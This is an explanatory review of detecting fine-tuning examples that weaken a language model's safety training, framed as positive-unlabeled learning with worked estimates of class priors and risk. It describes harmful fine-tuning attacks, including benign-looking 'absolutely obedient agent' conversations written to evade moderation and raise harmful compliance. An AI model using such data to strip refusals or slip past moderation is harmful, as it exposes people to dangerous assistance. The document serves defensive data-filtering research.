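# Finding fine-tuning examples that weaken safety when only harmful references are labeled

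## What is being looked for, and what is known in advance?

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a comparatively small set of examples, usually to fit it to a task. It can also weaken the model's safety training. A model that used to refuse requests for help with fraud or malware may begin to answer them, even when no fine-tuning example mentions anything harmful. Some examples seem to weaken safety more than others, so one remedy is to find them and remove them before training. Anyone trying this usually has a set of openly harmful examples from another source and a large pool of training data that is not labeled as good or bad. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem positive-unlabeled (PU) learning, which means training a classifier from known positives and an unlabeled mixture of positives and negatives.

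### Fine-tuning, refusal and attack success rate

The training examples are pairs of an instruction and a response. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that each response becomes more probable given its instruction. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as a search for the change in weights Δθ that minimizes

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

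where θ stands for the weights of the starting model, uᵢ for the i-th user request, aᵢ for the response to imitate and sᵢ for the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the request. The sum runs only over the training examples. If they include no harmful requests, nothing in the sum penalizes a change in how the model answers harmful requests, yet every example alters weights that the model also uses for those.

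Before fine-tuning, developers train the model for safety by showing it examples of refusals, or by using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model learns from people's judgments of its responses, until it declines most harmful requests. Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service typically do this once and then fine-tune the model on each customer's data. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains that these companies seldom repeat the safety training afterwards, because doing so for every customer costs too much and may reduce the performance the customer wanted. This is why there is interest in cleaning the data before fine-tuning.

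The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful test requests with which a model complies. It depends on the requests and on how compliance is judged. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. They had GPT-4 rate each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and counted only the 5s as successful attacks. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) used 520 requests and scored the responses in two ways. A keyword match counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success, while a GPT-3.5 judge also required the response to be of real help. For the same fine-tuned version of Llama 2, the keyword match gave an ASR of 95.3% and the judge gave 65.8%. ASRs from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and the useful comparisons are those within a single experiment.

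### What ordinary data does to refusal

In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful responses. They made a single pass through the data and, for Llama 2, used the officially recommended settings. After Alpaca, the share of test requests whose responses received the most harmful rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. After Dolly, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama 2. These experiments were designed to represent users with no harmful intent. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples raised the share much further, to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama 2.

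Newer models have the same weakness. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly and tested it on DirectHarm4, a benchmark of requests that tend to succeed against fine-tuned models. The ASR rose from 11% to 61.75% with Alpaca and to 80.5% with Dolly. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), as few as 100 examples from either collection sharply raised the ASR of a Llama 3.1 model. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated harmless data into nine languages and trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on it. Compliance with adversarial requests rose four-fold in some settings, but the outcome varied a good deal with the language and the model.

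The loss of safety also depends on the data. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 2 on SST2, a sentiment classification dataset, its harmfulness hardly changed. The choice of examples within a single dataset matters too. He and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their similarity, inside the model, to known harmful examples. The attack success rate (ASR) reached 71.0%, compared with 13.0% for 100 random examples and 34.6% for the whole dataset. This difference is the best reason to think there are particular examples to search for. The chosen examples were often lists, bullet points or math questions.

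### Why content filters miss these examples

A toxicity filter or a moderation model such as Meta's Llama Guard classifies the text it is given. But whether a training example weakens safety depends on how the fine-tuned model behaves after training on it. A bulleted list of packing tips may weaken safety even though it has no harmful content for a classifier to detect. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* about Llama Guard, MD-Judge and OpenAI's moderation service, which were all built to flag clearly harmful content.

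An experiment by Qi and colleagues shows that fine-tuning examples can weaken safety without containing harmful content. They wrote ten conversations in which the assistant takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out harmless instructions. No moderation tool they tried flagged any of the ten, and neither did their GPT-4 judge, which had given the top harmfulness score to all 100 of their openly harmful examples. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten raised its rate of harmful responses from 0% to 87.3%. Because they wrote these examples to evade moderation, the experiment doesn't show how common such examples are in ordinary data.

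*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test on ordinary data. The researchers had a language model grade the safety of all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning collection, and removed the worst-scoring fifth. A small Qwen 3 model trained on the rest had an attack success rate (ASR) of 47.3%, almost the same as the 47.7% after training on everything. When they instead removed the fifth whose effect on the weights most resembled that of unsafe responses, the ASR was 37%. The test requests carried adversarial suffixes, which are strings optimized to break down refusal, so the results measure resistance to attack and may not carry over to plain requests.

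A filter that flags none of these examples can still rank them, because it assigns each one a probability of being unsafe. Zhang and colleagues ranked Alpaca by Llama Guard's probability and trained Llama 3 on the 1,000 most suspect examples. The ASR on DirectHarm4 was 43.75%, compared with 36.75% for random examples and 18.75% for the 1,000 least suspect, so the more suspect examples did more damage. The ranking was less reliable on Dolly, where the most suspect examples gave 82.5% but the least suspect gave 66.75%, well above the 37% for random ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found something similar with a reward model, which scores the safety of a response from its text. Training Qwen3-8B on the fifth of Dolly rated riskiest gave an ASR of 59.8%, and training it on the safest fifth gave 5.5%, but the results for the fifths in between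 did not follow the ranking. The text of an example therefore gives some information about the damage it does, and sometimes a lot at the extremes of the ranking.

Why harmless text does this is less settled. Zhang and colleagues compared the internal activations of Llama 3 before and after benign fine-tuning and found that the model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but its general tendency to comply had grown. If that is right, an example on any subject can weaken safety just by rewarding unhesitating help.

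### The problem stated formally

The fine-tuning pool is U = {z₁, …, zₙ}, where each example z = (x, y) pairs an instruction x with a response y. Each example has a hidden label, which is 1 if the example is *safety-eroding*, meaning that including it makes the trained model comply with more harmful requests, and 0 otherwise. Some eroding examples are openly harmful, while others are *benign-looking eroding examples*, with no harmful content in the instruction or the response. A fixed yes-or-no label is a simplification, since an example's effect may depend on the model and the rest of the pool.

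Besides the pool, the searcher has a set of *harmful references*, each pairing a harmful request with a response that complies. These come from a different source than the pool, which Huang and colleagues make a condition of the problem because a searcher who already had the pool's harmful examples would have nothing to search for. Often the searcher also has *safe references*, which pair the same harmful requests with refusals.

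The searcher has no set of examples known to be harmless. Safe references cannot serve as one, because they show refusals of harmful requests, whereas the harmless part of an ordinary pool consists of recipes, summaries and arithmetic. Confirming that a given example does no damage would also take a lot of compute. The direct method would be to train the model with and without the example and compare the ASR, repeating this for each of the n examples. Even then, noise would probably hide the effect of a single example. When He and colleagues repeated their training on 100 random Alpaca examples five times, the ASR had a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points.

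The search assigns every example a score f(z), which ranks the pool by suspicion, and the searcher discards examples that score above a cutoff. A sensible cutoff depends on the *class prior* π, the share of the pool that is eroding (hidden label 1). Most detectors so far have not used an estimate of π. Zhang and colleagues and Reddy and colleagues both remove a fixed 20% of the pool.

Harmful references repeatedly come from two datasets. Pure-Bad consists of 100 openly harmful pairs that Qi and colleagues took from Anthropic's collection of red-teaming dialogues (attempts to provoke harmful output) and checked by hand. PKU-SafeRLHF is a much larger public dataset of prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe.

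| Study | Harmful references | Pool | Judge of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 10 pairs from Pure-Bad, all on illegal activities | Alpaca, Dolly | GPT-3.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Harmful requests with answers from an uncensored model | Alpaca, Dolly | Llama Guard 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 pairs from Pure-Bad | Alpaca, Dolly | Llama Guard 3 |
| Wang and colleagues | 3,000 unsafe examples from the Aegis or BeaverTails safety datasets | Alpaca, Dolly | Llama Guard 3 |
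| Reddy and colleagues | 43,469 unsafe pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF | Tulu 3 | HarmBench classifier |

In every row, somebody chose the references because their content was harmful, so none of them is a benign example, such as a packing list, that turned out to weaken a model's safety.

Since nobody knows the hidden labels, researchers judge a detector by how its choices affect a model's safety after training. In a *selection test*, they train a model on the examples the detector ranks highest and measure how far safety falls. In a *removal test*, they train a model on the pool without the flagged examples and measure how much safety is left.

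A detector can do well on selection and much less well on removal. With Llama 3.1 and Dolly, training on the 1,000 examples ranked highest by Zhang and colleagues' detector produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 84.75% on DirectHarm4, against 21.5% for random examples. Removing the detector's top 20% before training lowered the ASR from 80.5% to 47%, still well above the original model's 11%. Removal is harder because the detector must find nearly all the bad examples, while selection only requires it to identify a small number correctly. Removal may also fall short if part of the damage comes from fine-tuning in general, as *When Safety Routing Breaks* argues.

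### A pool of 100,000

An invented pool makes the quantities easier to follow. It holds 100,000 examples:

- 200 are openly harmful;
- 4,800 are benign-looking eroding examples;
- 95,000 are harmless.

The searcher also has 1,000 harmful references from another source, but doesn't know any of the three counts. The class prior is (200 + 4,800) / 100,000, or 5%.

Suppose a content filter works perfectly, flagging all 200 openly harmful examples and nothing else. It has still found only 4% of the 5,000 eroding examples, and removing those 200 lowers the share of eroding examples in the pool from 5% to about 4.8%. Deleting a random fifth of the pool would remove about 1,000 eroding examples, five times as many, but also about 19,000 harmless ones.

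These counts give all eroding examples equal weight, though some surely do more damage than others. An openly harmful pair probably does more harm than a typical benign-looking one, so the 200 may account for far more than 4% of the damage, and it makes sense to remove them first. The other 4,800 are not necessarily negligible. He and colleagues picked 100 Alpaca examples that did at least as much damage to Llama 2 as the 100 Pure-Bad pairs, with an ASR of 71.0% against 65.8%.

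## How does positive-unlabeled learning work when its assumptions hold?

An unlabeled example in the pool may be harmless, or it may weaken safety without anyone having identified it, and there is no way to tell which from the data alone. Bekker and Davis (2018) explain in their survey, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, that PU methods therefore have to assume something about how people chose the labeled positives, the features of the two classes, or both. Most methods assume that the labeled positives are a random sample of all positives.

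Suppose for now that this is true of the harmful references, so that they represent every kind of eroding example, including those that look benign. The searcher can then rank the pool correctly without knowing the class prior π. If the searcher does know π, they can also work out how many of the flagged examples are eroding.

### Labels chosen at random

PU papers write x for the features of an example, y for its class and s for whether it has a label. In the fine-tuning problem, x describes a whole instruction-response pair, in whatever numerical form the classifier receives it. The class y is 1 for an eroding example and 0 for a harmless one, and s is 1 for a reference. The *propensity* is the probability that a positive with features x has a label:

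e(x) = p(s = 1 | x, y = 1)

The *selected completely at random* (SCAR) assumption is that e(x) has the same value, c, for every positive. It implies that labeled positives have the same distribution of features as positives in general. Elkan and Noto (2008) named the assumption in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*.

Harmful references are unlikely to be a random sample of the eroding examples. In the invented pool, 96% of the eroding examples look benign, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 960 benign-looking ones, but real reference sets contain none.

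Labeled positives can come from the pool itself or from a separate source. Bekker and Davis use the term *single-training-set* scheme for drawing one dataset and labeling some of its positives. *Single-sample Versus Case-control Sampling Scheme for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk, 2023) gives the example of a poll that asks randomly chosen people whether they text while driving. Those who admit it are the labeled positives, and the rest are a mixture of positives and negatives. The *case-control* scheme uses two separate datasets, such as a register of patients with a disease and a sample of the general population. Harmful references taken from another source fit the case-control scheme.

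The two schemes leave different unlabeled sets behind. Labeling positives within a dataset takes them out of the unlabeled part, where the share of positives falls from π to

π(1 − c) / (1 − πc)

If the searcher found and labeled 1,000 of the 5,000 eroding examples in the invented pool, c would be 20%, and about 4% of the remaining 99,000 examples would be eroding. If the references came from outside the pool, the share would stay at 5%. The difference is small here, but Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk found that a method built for one scheme can do significantly worse on data from the other, especially when at least half of the positives have labels. Researchers still confuse the two schemes. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025), which introduced the first benchmark for comparing PU methods, found that existing tests favor the single-training-set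 scheme and don't account for this shift in the unlabeled data.

### Why a simple classifier ranks correctly

The simplest PU method trains an ordinary classifier to distinguish the references from the pool, as if every example in the pool were harmless. Some of the pool examples do erode safety, but Elkan and Noto showed that under SCAR, treating them as harmless does not affect the ranking.

Let g(x) be the classifier's estimate of p(s = 1 | x), the probability that an example with features x is a reference. Only positives have labels, so an example with a label is certainly positive, and

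p(s = 1 | x) = p(s = 1, y = 1 | x)
= p(s = 1 | x, y = 1) · p(y = 1 | x)
= c · p(y = 1 | x)

SCAR lets us write c as a constant in the last line, so an example with a higher g(x) also has a higher probability of being eroding. Treating hidden positives as negatives lowers every probability by the same factor without changing their order. If c varied with x, an example could rank highly just because people often label examples of its kind.

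The scores do need converting before anyone reads them as probabilities. Combining the 1,000 references with the invented pool gives 6,000 eroding examples, of which 1,000 have labels, so c is 1/6. An ideal g(x) can never exceed c, which means that the usual cutoff of 0.5 would flag nothing at all. For an unlabeled example, Elkan and Noto derive

p(y = 1 | x, s = 0) = [(1 − c) / c] · [g(x) / (1 − g(x))]

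With c = 1/6, the first factor is 5. A score of 0.01 corresponds to a 5% chance of being eroding, a score of 0.09 to about 50%, and a score of 1/6 to certainty. Computing c this way requires π, which we cannot estimate using references from a separate source without further assumptions.

Elkan and Noto tested their methods on a problem with the same layout. Their positives were 2,453 records from a specialized database of proteins involved in signaling across cell membranes. The pool was 4,906 records from SwissProt, a general protein database. They had already searched the pool by hand and found 348 positives, so they could check the results. Their methods outperformed the best previously published method.

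More recent simulations also suggest that the problem is fairly easy under SCAR. In *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, Weng and Engelhard (2026) simulated patients whose illness might be diagnosed only after the study ended, so patients without a diagnosis were unlabeled. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive ranks above a randomly chosen negative. When the timing of diagnosis did not depend on the patients' features, nearly every method reached 0.90, the highest value possible in that simulation. When it did, the methods that assume SCAR fell behind.

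Avoiding the assumption when it is true also has drawbacks. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) compared a SCAR method with one that lets the propensity vary. On data where SCAR held, the SCAR method was more accurate on most of the datasets and took much less time to train.

### Estimating errors without negative examples

PU learning can estimate how often a classifier misclassifies harmless examples, even when no harmless examples are labeled. The searcher can use this estimate to get an error rate and choose a cutoff, which a ranking does not provide. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) gives the derivation for the case-control scheme.

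Let f(x) be a score, with positive values meaning that the classifier flags the example. A loss function assigns a penalty to each score, depending on the correct label, and the *risk* R is the average loss over the pool. It has one part for eroding examples and one for harmless ones:

R = π Rₚ⁺ + (1 − π) Rₙ⁻

Rₚ⁺ is the average loss on eroding examples when the label is "eroding", and Rₙ⁻ is the average loss on harmless examples when the label is "harmless". The references give an estimate of Rₚ⁺. There is no labeled data for Rₙ⁻, but the searcher can obtain it by subtraction, because the pool is a mixture of the two classes:

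p(x) = π p(x | y = 1) + (1 − π) p(x | y = 0)

Suppose the searcher labels the entire pool "harmless" and computes the average loss, Rᵤ⁻. This average has the same two components as the pool:

Rᵤ⁻ = π Rₚ⁻ + (1 − π) Rₙ⁻

Here Rₚ⁻ is the average loss on eroding examples under the false label "harmless". Under SCAR the references represent the eroding examples, so the searcher can estimate Rₚ⁻ by giving the references that false label too. Rearranging gives

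(1 − π) Rₙ⁻ = Rᵤ⁻ − π Rₚ⁻

and putting this into the formula for the risk gives

R = π Rₚ⁺ + Rᵤ⁻ − π Rₚ⁻

All three averages now come from the references and the pool. Researchers call this estimate the *unbiased PU risk* because, for any fixed classifier, it is correct on average over repeated samples if π is right and SCAR holds. Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk show that under the single-training-set scheme, Rᵤ⁻ has to be an average over all the data, including the labeled positives.

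The estimate can be surprisingly precise. Kiryo and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, PU learning is likely to beat ordinary learning from labeled positives and negatives when

π/√nₚ + 1/√nᵤ < (1 − π)/√nₙ

where nₚ, nᵤ and nₙ are the numbers of labeled positives, unlabeled examples and labeled negatives. With π = 5%, 1,000 references and a pool of 100,000, this holds for any nₙ up to about 40,000. If the references really represented the eroding examples, having no confirmed harmless examples would be a minor handicap.

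### A worked case

The same subtraction gives the precision of a rule, meaning the share of flagged examples that are really eroding. Suppose that a rule flags 90% of references it was not trained on and 6% of the invented pool, and that π is 5%. Count each error as a loss of 1. Labeling everything "harmless" makes every flag an error, so Rₚ⁻ is 0.90 and Rᵤ⁻ is 0.06. Then

(1 − π) Rₙ⁻ = 0.06 − 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.015

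Flagged harmless examples therefore make up 1.5% of the pool. Harmless examples are 95% of the pool, so the false positive rate is 0.015 / 0.95, or about 1.6%. Flagged eroding examples make up 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% of the pool, so the precision is 0.045 / 0.06 = 75%. In numbers of examples:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eroding | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 1,500 | 93,500 | 95,000 |
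| Total | 6,000 | 94,000 | 100,000 |

Removing the flagged examples would lower the eroding share of the pool from 5% to about 0.5%, at the cost of 1,500 harmless examples.

Treating the whole pool as harmless would give a very different precision of 13%, because the 900 flagged references would count as successes and the 6,000 flagged pool examples as errors. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) shows that the class prior makes it possible to correct such figures.

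The 75% precision depends heavily on π. If π were 2%, the same rule would have a precision of 0.02 × 0.90 / 0.06, or 30%. Having few references affects the precision less. With only 100 references, the 90% would have a standard error of 3 percentage points, which would shift the 75% by 2.5 points.

### When the estimate falls below zero

Training a neural network to minimize the unbiased risk can produce an impossible result. Imagine a network that has memorized the 1,000 references. It flags all of them and nothing in the pool. The estimated contribution of harmless examples is then

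Rᵤ⁻ − π Rₚ⁻ = 0 − 0.05 × 1 = −0.05

although a real error rate cannot be negative. If the references represent the eroding examples, a network that had learned what they have in common would also flag thousands of examples in the pool. This one has learned to recognize particular references.

Minimizing the estimated risk encourages this because the estimate includes the term −π Rₚ⁻, so it falls as the references' loss under the false label "harmless" rises. In the derivation, Rᵤ⁻ rises along with Rₚ⁻ because the pool contains similar examples. But a flexible network can raise the scores of the references alone, which increases Rₚ⁻ without increasing Rᵤ⁻.

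With some loss functions, the estimated risk can fall without limit. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−f)) for the label "eroding" and ln(1 + e^f) for the label "harmless", and the first minus the second is exactly −f. The two terms for the references, π Rₚ⁺ − π Rₚ⁻, therefore equal −π times their average score. With π = 5%, each extra point on the references' average score lowers the estimated risk by 0.05 if the pool's scores don't change.

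Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated the problem on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They treated even digits as positives and trained a network with nearly 80,000 parameters on 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. The network's estimated risk on the training data kept falling and went below zero. On test data, the network at first performed better than one trained on 100 positives and 50 labeled negatives, but ended up worse.

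Chance is unlikely to produce a clearly negative estimate in a pool as large as the invented one. Kiryo and colleagues give an upper bound on the probability that a classifier fixed in advance produces a negative estimate. With 1,000 references and a pool of 100,000, the bound is below one in a trillion for a classifier with a false positive rate of 1.6%. If π is correct and the references are representative, a negative estimate therefore points to overfitting, meaning that the network has adapted to the particular examples it was trained on.

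Their remedy, the *non-negative PU* estimator (nnPU), replaces a negative estimate for the harmless examples with zero:

R = π Rₚ⁺ + max{0, Rᵤ⁻ − π Rₚ⁻}

The algorithm trains on small batches. If the harmless part of the estimate for a batch is above a chosen tolerance, the algorithm takes an ordinary step to reduce the total risk. If it is below, the algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction, usually a smaller one, which raises the harmless part and undoes some of the memorization. Rounding negative values up to zero biases the estimator by raising its average, but this bias shrinks exponentially as the data grow. In the MNIST experiment, nnPU had the lowest final test risk of the three methods.

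Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, propose a simpler correction, which takes the absolute value:

R = π Rₚ⁺ + |Rᵤ⁻ − π Rₚ⁻|

An estimate of −0.05 now adds 0.05 to the risk, so ordinary minimization pushes the estimate back toward zero without a reverse step. The correction also keeps Rₚ⁺, which nnPU's reverse step leaves out, so the network keeps learning to recognize the references. Hammoudeh and Lowd found the accuracy similar to nnPU's or slightly better.

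Both corrections stop a network from exploiting the subtraction, but neither adds information about which examples are eroding. The subtraction still depends on π and on SCAR. A low π causes further difficulties that researchers are still working on. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) develops another non-negative estimator for cases where one class is much smaller and the hidden positives are hard to distinguish from negatives.

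### A recent method with the same assumption

Some newer methods don't need to be trained on each new dataset. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on many artificial PU problems. Their model, PUICL, takes a table of labeled positives and unlabeled examples and returns a probability for each unlabeled example in a single pass. On 20 benchmarks made from existing tabular datasets, it had a higher average AUC and accuracy than four standard PU methods.

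Every artificial problem used to train PUICL satisfies SCAR. To make each one, Liu and colleagues generated a labeled dataset, split it at random, deleted the negatives from one part and hid the labels in the other. The labeled and hidden positives therefore came from the same distribution. PUICL may save a searcher time and tuning, but its training included no problems in which the references differed in kind from the hidden positives.

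Published results for PU methods may also be better than someone cleaning a fine-tuning pool could expect to get. The 2025 benchmark study found that many algorithms rely on a validation set containing labeled negatives to choose settings or decide when to stop training, and someone with only harmful examples labeled has no such set.

PU learning has been applied to at least one safety problem in generative AI. *Positive-Unlabeled Diffusion Models for Preventing Sensitive Data Generation* (2025) trains image generators using labeled sensitive images and an unlabeled collection that may contain more of them. In tests on eight dataset combinations, the method increased the share of generated images that were not sensitive, without reducing image quality. The sensitive images in those tests are recognizable from their content. No published experiment appears to apply a standard PU estimator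 to examples that weaken a language model's safety.

### Finding openly harmful examples in a mixed pool

The closest experiments hide openly harmful examples in a fine-tuning pool, then try to find them. Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, did this without any harmful references. They built pools of 3,000 question-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset labeled for harmfulness, in which 10% to 30% of the pairs were harmful. Their method, SAFT, takes the language model's internal activations for each pair, subtracts the pool's average, and finds the direction along which the pairs vary most. Pairs far from the average along this direction score highly, on the assumption that harmful pairs are the outliers.

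When 25% of the data was harmful, Llama 2 gave harmful responses to 39.9% of test questions after ordinary fine-tuning. Filtering the data with SAFT first reduced this to 28.8%, while removing the same number of pairs at random gave 37.9%. SAFT's detection was only moderately accurate. At 30% harmful data, it removed about 530 of the 900 harmful pairs (59%) along with about 450 benign ones, so 54% of the pairs it flagged were harmful.

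These figures would be much worse in a pool with fewer harmful examples. SAFT flagged about 22% of the benign pairs. If it kept that rate and still found 59% of the harmful examples in a pool where π is 5%, its precision would be about 13%. It could easily do worse, because rare harmful examples have less influence on the direction of greatest variation.

Choi and colleagues trained a model on only the pairs labeled benign, as if a perfect filter had removed everything harmful. Its rate of harmful responses was 32.0%, slightly higher than the 29.6% after filtering with SAFT. They suggest that some pairs labeled benign also weaken safety and that SAFT removes some of them. The difference is small and comes from a single setting.

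SAFT scores pairs without any labeled positives, and Choi and colleagues chose its cutoff using 100 pairs labeled harmful or benign, so it is not a PU estimator.

Data attribution uses harmful references. It estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output, often through *gradient similarity*, which measures how similarly two examples change the model. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), researchers mixed 250 openly harmful examples with 4,750 from a cleaned version of Alpaca, making 5% of the pool harmful. They fine-tuned a model on the mixture and traced its harmful responses back to the training data. Their method, RepT, identified the harmful examples with nearly 100% precision.

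The result is impressive, but the task was easier than SAFT's. The harmful examples came from a different dataset than the benign ones, so a detector could succeed partly by recognizing the dataset. In SAFT's main experiments, both came from BeaverTails. Fine-tuning on the clean Alpaca examples alone also had little effect on safety in this experiment, which suggests that there were few examples that looked benign but weakened safety.

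Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, looked for much rarer examples. They took 41,573 ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset and added either 97 unsafe examples from ToxicChat or 65 from XSTest-Response, around 0.2% of the pool in either case. They also added over 100 safe responses to unsafe requests. They screened the pool with Llama Guard, checked the flagged examples by hand, and kept the unsafe ones as references. They then ranked the whole pool by gradient similarity to these references.

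The ranking scored up to 7.5% better than existing detectors, including Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service, on a measure that combines precision and recall. Models trained on the filtered data were also safer. But the safety tests used only 30 held-out requests for ToxicChat and 20 for XSTest-Response, so a single response changes the attack success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points. The references came from the pool itself, which makes this the single-training-set scheme, but they were not selected at random because Llama Guard had to classify each one as unsafe.

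*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, comes closer to satisfying the SCAR assumption. Its pool contains fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 UltraChat conversations, and its references come from held-out parts of the same unsafe datasets. Attribution methods did substantially worse when the pool also contained refusals of toxic requests, which are safe but resemble the unsafe examples in style. On some of the benchmark's tasks, simpler methods such as language-model classifiers did as well as attribution or better.

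Attribution filtering ranks examples by their similarity to the references. It doesn't use π or estimate how many harmless examples it flags, so it isn't PU estimation either. The refusals would make the task harder for a PU method too. SCAR concerns only which positives have labels, so it can hold even when many harmless examples look almost the same as eroding ones.

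## Can the share of safety-eroding examples be estimated?

The worked case in the previous section assumed that π, the share of the pool that erodes safety, was 5%. In practice, a searcher would have to estimate π. Good methods exist for doing this from references and an unlabeled pool, but they measure the share of the pool that is distributed like the references. In the invented pool, the references are all openly harmful, so even a perfect estimate of that share would be 0.2% rather than 5%.

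### How π sets the cutoff

A searcher can rank the pool and compare two rankings without knowing π. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* proves that, in expectation, the classifier that better separates labeled positives from the pool also better separates positives from negatives. But the searcher needs π to decide how far down the ranking to cut.

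Let w(x) be the number of times more common an example is among eroding examples than in the pool as a whole:

w(x) = p(x | y = 1) / p(x)

Under SCAR, the references and the pool are enough to estimate w(x). Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an example is eroding:

p(y = 1 | x) = π w(x)

Suppose the searcher wants to remove every example that is more likely than not to be eroding. The correct cutoff for w(x) is then 1/(2π), which is 10 if π is 5%. A searcher who underestimates π as 2% will set the cutoff at 25 and remove nothing, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and so w(x) cannot exceed 1/0.05 = 20. One who overestimates π as 10% will set the cutoff at 5 and waste harmless data by removing examples with as little as a 25% chance of being eroding.

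Some methods also use π during training. It is a weight in the nnPU risk, and *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses it to decide which pool examples to leave out. On each pass through the data, the method sets aside the highest-scoring share π of the pool and trains the classifier to distinguish the references from the rest of the pool. This is meant to stop the classifier from learning that hidden positives are negatives. In the invented pool, the method would set aside 5,000 examples with π at 5%, but only 200 with π at 0.2%. In the second case, at least 4,800 eroding examples would stay in the training data labeled "harmless".

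Many PU papers leave the estimation of π to others. Hammoudeh and Lowd, for example, treat it as known.

### Fitting the references inside the pool

*Mixture proportion estimation* is the task of finding how much of a mixture comes from one of its components, given a sample of the mixture and a sample of that component. Here the mixture is the pool and the sampled component is the references. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) defines the target as the largest α for which

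p(x) = α r(x) + (1 − α) g(x)

where r(x) is the distribution of the references and g(x) may be any probability distribution at all. In other words, it is the largest share of the pool that could have the same distribution as the references.

Suppose half of the references are about weapons and half are about fraud, while 1% of the pool resembles the weapons references and 4% resembles the fraud references. The largest possible α is 2%, because any higher value would require more weapons examples than the pool contains. At α = 2%, the remaining fraud examples, 3% of the pool, must belong to g(x).

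The same reasoning works for any set S of possible examples. If u(S) is the share of the pool in S and r(S) is the share of the references in S, then α r(S) cannot exceed u(S). The largest possible α is therefore the smallest value of u(S) / r(S) over all sets that contain some references. The ratio is 1% / 50% = 2% for the weapons examples and 4% / 50% = 8% for the fraud examples, so α is at most 2%.

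### Why the share may not be identifiable

Even when the references represent the eroding examples perfectly, the largest α can exceed π. Suppose that 3% of a pool is eroding and another 2% is harmless but has exactly the same distribution as the references. The pool would look the same if all 5% were eroding. No amount of data could distinguish the two cases, because the searcher never sees a sample of harmless examples alone. The largest α is 5% in both cases, so it overstates π in the first, where π is 3%.

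The *irreducibility* assumption rules this out. It requires that the negatives' distribution not be a mixture containing the positives' distribution. If it holds, the largest α equals π.

The two classes may still overlap. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different means, where every value is possible for both classes. Irreducibility holds as long as the positives' curve is at least as wide as the negatives', because far enough out in one tail, negatives become vanishingly rare relative to positives. Elkan and Noto's own way of estimating π is correct only if the classes do not overlap at all.

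Irreducibility alone does not guarantee a usable estimate, because the estimate may approach π arbitrarily slowly as the data grow. Researchers therefore often assume an *anchor set*, a region that contains some positives and no negatives. For a fine-tuning pool, this could be a group of harmful requests with detailed, compliant answers. It seems reasonable to expect such a region in the full text of the examples, but it may be missing from the numerical summary that an estimator uses, where a harmless lesson on computer security might look the same as instructions for an attack.

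*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more general condition and a resampling procedure that adapts existing estimators to it. The method requires weaker assumptions about the negatives, but it still needs a sample from the positive component.

### The kernel estimator

Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, developed an efficient algorithm and proved how quickly its estimate approaches the true share. The algorithm uses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two examples, to represent a whole dataset as a single point. This point is the average position of the dataset's examples in a space with very many dimensions, written μᵤ for the pool and μᵣ for the references.

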